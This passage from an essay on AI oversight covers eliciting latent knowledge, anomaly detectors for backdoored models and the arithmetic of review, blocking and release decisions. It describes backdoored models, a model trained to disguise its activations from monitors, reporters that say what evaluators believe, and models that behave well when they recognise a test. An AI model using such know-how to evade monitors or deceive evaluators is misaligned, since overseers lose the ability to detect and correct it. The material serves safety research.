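Kästner and Crook also reply to the argument about length. One image network's mechanism for detecting curves involves more than 50,000 weights, but researchers described it in a few sentences. They then set the weights of a new network by hand to follow that description, and the new network responded to images much as the original did. This is impressive evidence that one simple function can be described briefly, but it doesn't show that a hidden goal in a language model could be described as briefly. Kästner and Crook accept that such research is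 expensive, may be worthwhile only when the stakes are high, and may be irrelevant to some decisions.

### A reporter that says what people would believe

A stronger argument for looking inside a model comes from questions that people can't check. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a hypothetical AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. A predictor forecasts what a camera will show after each possible sequence of actions, and the system chooses the sequence whose predicted video looks best to people. Some sequences might replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera. To forecast the video correctly, the predictor must somehow represent the tampering, but the video doesn't show it.

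The developers therefore train a reporter, an extra part of the network that uses the predictor's internal states to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" They can train it only on cases where people know the answer. The reporter might become a direct translator, which puts what the predictor represents into words, or a human simulator, which works out what a person would believe after watching the video.

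| What happens | Can people label it correctly? | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays in place | Yes | "It is there" | "It is there" |
| A robber visibly takes it | Yes | "It is gone" | "It is gone" |
| A robber swaps in a perfect fake | No | "It is gone" | "It is there" |

The two reporters give the same answers throughout training, so they have the same loss, and more examples of the same kind wouldn't separate them. If people sometimes mislabel the training cases, the human simulator gets a lower loss because it reproduces their mistakes. The overseer in the invented example of approved actions could build cases that distinguished the two rules, but nobody can label the cases that would distinguish the reporters.

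One reply is to change the training to favor the direct translator. A human simulator gives the same answer whenever the video looks the same, so developers could reward answers that vary with the predictor's internal state. *ELK prize results*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), the nonprofit where Christiano and colleagues wrote their report, gives a counterexample. A reporter could use the internal state as a source of random numbers to pick any answer consistent with the video, so its answers would vary without being honest.

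Another reply is that models' knowledge is often easy to read in practice. *Attention Gathers, MLPs Compose* (2026) describes how Mallen and colleagues trained "quirky" models to make systematic errors in certain contexts, such as when a prompt mentioned Bob. Probes of the middle layers often recovered the right answer anyway. This is encouraging, but the researchers had to know the right answers already to tell that the probes had worked.

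*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) proposes telling a model during training how good its evaluator is, with the evaluator's quality varying from example to example. In deployment, developers would ask for the behavior suited to an ideal evaluator. The method relies on the model extrapolating correctly to an evaluator better than any it encountered in training, and developers could not check this directly.

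*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proves that the problem extends beyond the vault example. When an evaluator makes no mistakes during training but would make some elsewhere, a training method that has no preference among equally good performers may produce an agent that says what the evaluator would believe. When the evaluator does make mistakes during training, and an agent can learn to predict them, every agent that performs perfectly will say what the evaluator would believe.

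The first result shows that dishonesty is possible but does not establish how likely it is. Among solutions with the same score, real training may produce some more often than others, and those might happen to be honest. The theorem also covers only feedback that depends on behavior. Friedl and colleagues suggest using interpretability methods to provide feedback, which would require methods that can detect what a model believes.

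### Flagging outputs that arise in an unusual way

Overseers might not need to read a model's beliefs if they could tell when it was reaching a familiar output by an unfamiliar route. Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* proposes to do this in three steps:

1. Collect trusted cases in which the diamond appears on camera because it is really there.
2. Find an explanation, in terms of the predictor's weights, of why it forecasts a visible diamond in those cases. For example, it may represent light reflecting off a stable arrangement of atoms.
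3. For each new case, check whether the same explanation accounts for the forecast.

If a robber swaps an object for a perfect fake between two frames, the forecast video looks the same, but the usual explanation for it no longer applies. An overseer could raise an alarm without knowing what the robber had done. This differs from looking for unusual inputs, because a model can process an ordinary input in an unusual way, or the reverse. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) adds that people may not need a detailed description of each mechanism, as long as they can identify the boundaries between mechanisms.

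The second step is the difficult one. When ARC made the proposal in 2022, it had no adequate definition of an explanation and thought that finding explanations might be impossible. Researchers have therefore tested methods that replace the explanation with something simpler.

*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025) tested whether detectors fitted to models' internal states on easy questions, which the models answered normally, could identify when a model was using a faulty rule on harder questions. The detectors did well on some tasks, but for Llama 3.1 8B the average AUROC was below 0.8 on every task except arithmetic, and often close to 0.5. On some of these tasks, Llama had not properly learned the faulty rule. In an earlier version of the test, every normal prompt contained the name Alice, so detectors could do well by detecting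 the name. Adding more names usually made the test harder. Johnston and colleagues conclude that such detectors may be useful when the stakes are low, but are not ready for high-stakes use.

Keenan, Leckie and Erfani had better results with a different approach in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026). They make many small random changes to a model's weights and record how the loss on each input changes. If two inputs depend on the same mechanism, their losses should move together. An input whose loss correlates only weakly with those of trusted examples is suspicious.

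Researchers trained Gemma 2B to give a hostile reply whenever a user's biography suggested that the user was a software engineer. Their method detected these cases with an AUROC of 0.982, compared with 0.761 for the best method based on activations. When they trained a model to make its activations look normal while it misbehaved, their method scored 1.000 and the best activation-based method scored 0.910.

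These are strong results on planted faults, but the hostile reply was always the same few words, and a fault that arises by accident may share more of its mechanism with normal behavior. The method also takes much more computation than reading activations, and it needs examples whose mechanisms, not just outputs, an overseer already trusts. It measures how closely a new case resembles these trusted examples, so it is still a form of prediction and doesn't explain normal behavior in the way ARC had in mind, though it is harder to evade by disguising activations.

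The Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) priorities have shifted. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* lists anomaly detection as an optional part of a plan to estimate how often a model would cause a catastrophe, then train the model until the estimate is acceptably low.

### Choosing transcripts for human review

Suppose an overseer has 10,000 transcripts, and 1% are bad. A detector flags 80% of the bad ones and 5% of the good ones.

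| | Bad | Good | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 | 495 | 575 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 9,405 | 9,425 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Only about 14% of the flagged transcripts are bad, but that is 14 times the overall rate. Reading all 575 would turn up 80 bad transcripts, compared with about six in a random sample of the same size.

Prediction alone is enough for choosing which transcripts a person should review, because the person judges each one before anyone acts on the flag. A false alarm wastes a few minutes of reading. The predictor can rely on a feature that correlates with deception, as long as the flagged transcripts include many more deceptive ones than a random sample would.

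The overseer needs recent measurements of the share of bad transcripts caught and the false-alarm rate on similar transcripts. Reading some unflagged transcripts is also worthwhile, because the 20 misses may have something in common, like the false denials to free users that one of the FAR.AI probes almost always missed. Because only 20 of the 9,425 unflagged transcripts are bad, the overseer would have to read about 1,300 at random for a 95% chance of finding at least one.

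### Blocking an action

If the same detector blocked actions automatically, 495 of the 575 blocked actions would be harmless. That is about 6.2 harmless actions for every harmful one, so blocking is worthwhile only if the average harm prevented by stopping a harmful action is more than 6.2 times the average harm caused by blocking a harmless one. Delaying a money transfer until someone confirms it could easily meet this standard, but shutting down a hospital's scheduling system probably would not.

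The overseer can also make this calculation without an explanation. The result depends on the false-alarm rate at the threshold in use, which can be well above the intended rate on new tasks, as it was in Gao's tests.

A second detector can reduce the number of wrongful blocks. Keenan and colleagues suggest using a monitor that needs little compute to find candidates and their own method, which needs more, to confirm them. If the second detector also raised false alarms on 5% of harmless actions and caught 90% of harmful ones, the pair would block 72 harmful actions and about 25 harmless ones, but would now miss 28 harmful ones.

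This assumes the detectors make unrelated mistakes. They may not, since Johnston and colleagues found that tasks that were easy for one detector were usually easy for the others. The overseer should therefore measure how well the detectors work as a pair. If a single missed action could cause irreversible harm, the system also needs a safeguard that works when both detectors fail, such as not giving the model access to the relevant controls.

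### Clearing a model for release

The detector that works well for review can't establish that the transcripts it leaves unflagged are safe. About one in 471 of those is bad, so over a million uses of the model, the detector would miss roughly 2,000 bad transcripts. The number of alarms is also weak evidence of whether the model is safe. A harmless model would trigger 575 alarms in 10,000 transcripts, rather than 500, if the detector's false-alarm rate were 5.75% instead of 5%, and overseers rarely know the rate that precisely.

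Direct testing has a similar limit. If a model passes 10,000 independent tests without a failure, an overseer can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 3 in 10,000. At a million uses a day, that still allows up to about 300 failures daily, which may be acceptable if the failures are mild and reversible.

Even this estimate depends on assumptions that connect a test score to performance on new cases, which *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) calls generalization conditions. The test inputs must resemble those the model will receive after release, and the model must behave the same way on both. The first condition would fail if the model that inserts vulnerabilities only in 2024 were tested only on 2023 prompts. The second would fail if a model behaved well because it recognized the test.

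Testing becomes impractical for rare catastrophes, even if the conditions hold. 4o4 AI's *Competing with sampling* describes an example from ARC in which a catastrophe requires three independent events, each with a probability of one in a million. The catastrophe then has a probability of one in 10¹⁸, so estimating it by running the model would take about 10¹⁸ trials. An overseer who knew that the events were independent could instead measure each one separately, with about 3 million trials apiece, and multiply the estimated probabilities.

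The calculation is reliable only if the explanation behind it is correct. If the three conditions always occurred together, the real probability would be one in a million, a trillion times higher than the estimate. The overseer therefore needs evidence about why the conditions occur as well as how often.

ARC is trying to develop methods that estimate a network's outputs better than random sampling can. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) reports success on simple networks with random weights, which are far less complicated than a trained language model. In an earlier experiment on small language models, described in 4o4 AI's *A bird's eye view of ARC's research*, a related method estimated the probability of rare outputs better than sampling did, but no better than red-teaming, the deliberate search for inputs that cause failures.

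*Obstacles in ARC's agenda* raises the more basic objection that a model's scheming may have no effect on its performance in training, so a method that looks for explanations of that performance might miss it. In a later comment, a member of ARC says the organization has much clearer answers to most such questions in 2026 than it did in 2025.

For now, good forecasts can support releasing a model whose likely failures are frequent enough to measure and mild enough to correct. They can't establish that a model has no hidden goal or will never cause a rare catastrophe. No available explanation can establish this for a large model either, so a developer has to limit what the model could do if it misbehaved, or not release it.

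### Finding the cause of a fault

An overseer may be able to predict when a fault will occur without knowing what to change. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that translates "the doctor" into Spanish as the masculine "el doctor". Suppose one unit causes this choice, and in the available data all doctors are men and all men are doctors. The unit might respond to doctors, in which case the model is relying on a stereotype, or to men, in which case it is translating gender correctly. Both explanations predict the same translations on these data. An overseer could distinguish them by testing the model on sentences about female doctors and male nurses.

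To establish what caused a fault, the overseer has to change the suspected cause and see whether the fault disappears. Lee and colleagues identify three common problems with interventions on internal states. An intervention may also affect other behaviors, it may work on some inputs but not on similar ones, and several different features may seem to control the same behavior. In one study they cite, researchers found a feature for refusing requests by running a model on chat conversations, but the feature did not work the same way on ordinary web text.

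Such repairs sometimes succeed. Increasing the activity of features related to regular expressions, which are patterns for searching text, made one model better at coding tasks that required such expressions. This is good evidence that the features affect that skill, although it doesn't rule out other causes of the original errors.

Many faults can be fixed without an internal explanation, such as Claude's replies in Russian, which came from faulty training data, and Gemma's error over misleading parameter names. An overseer who can correct the data or the prompt only needs to show that the correction removes the fault and causes no new ones. Understanding the internal mechanism matters when the overseer wants to edit the model itself or check whether retraining has removed a behavior or only hidden it.

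### Forecasting conduct in unprecedented situations

*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) proves that a complete record of an AI system's behavior in one environment may not determine what the system will do in another, even if it is competent and its goal is known.

In their example, an AI system chooses between treatments A and B to get the best average outcome. It has learned exactly how well each works for ordinary patients. Doctors then want to use it for patients who also take a second drug that holds their blood pressure at a particular level. A world model is the system's internal picture of what causes what, and the table gives success rates under two possible world models.

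| | Ordinary patients, both world models | With the second drug, first world model | With the second drug, second world model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment A | 40% | 20% | 80% |
| Treatment B | 60% | 80% | 40% |

Both world models imply the same results for ordinary patients, including how often each outcome occurs at each level of blood pressure. The system would choose B for those patients with either model. With the second drug, it would still choose B if it had the first world model, but would switch to A if it had the second world model. An overseer who had watched the system treat a million ordinary patients would not know whether to expect A or B.

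Past behavior can still rule out some decisions in a new environment, and Bellot and colleagues derive a formula for when the record is enough to do so. Ruling out a decision tends to be easier if the new condition was already common in the old environment, for example if many ordinary patients had the blood pressure that the second drug produces. An overseer can therefore rely on forecasts more when a situation is a new mixture of familiar conditions than when the conditions themselves are new.

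*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) predicts whether a model will succeed at a task by rating how much of each ability the task requires and comparing this with the model's measured abilities. A model that scores 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four abilities should fail a task that requires 0, 4, 1 and 0, because its second ability is too low. Predictors based on these ratings outperformed other methods, especially on tasks unlike those used to fit them. They are useful for forecasting whether a model can do something, but not whether it would choose to do something harmful that is well within its abilities.

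Forecasting what a system will choose in a situation that nobody can stage requires evidence about the world model and goals that produce its decisions, and its past behavior may not provide that evidence. *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* proposes training AI assistants to predict the results of interventions on a model's internal states. Such an assistant would have to learn something about how the model works, and researchers could check its predictions by carrying out the interventions. The accuracy of its forecasts for situations that can't be staged would still depend on whether the mechanisms it learned about also operate there.
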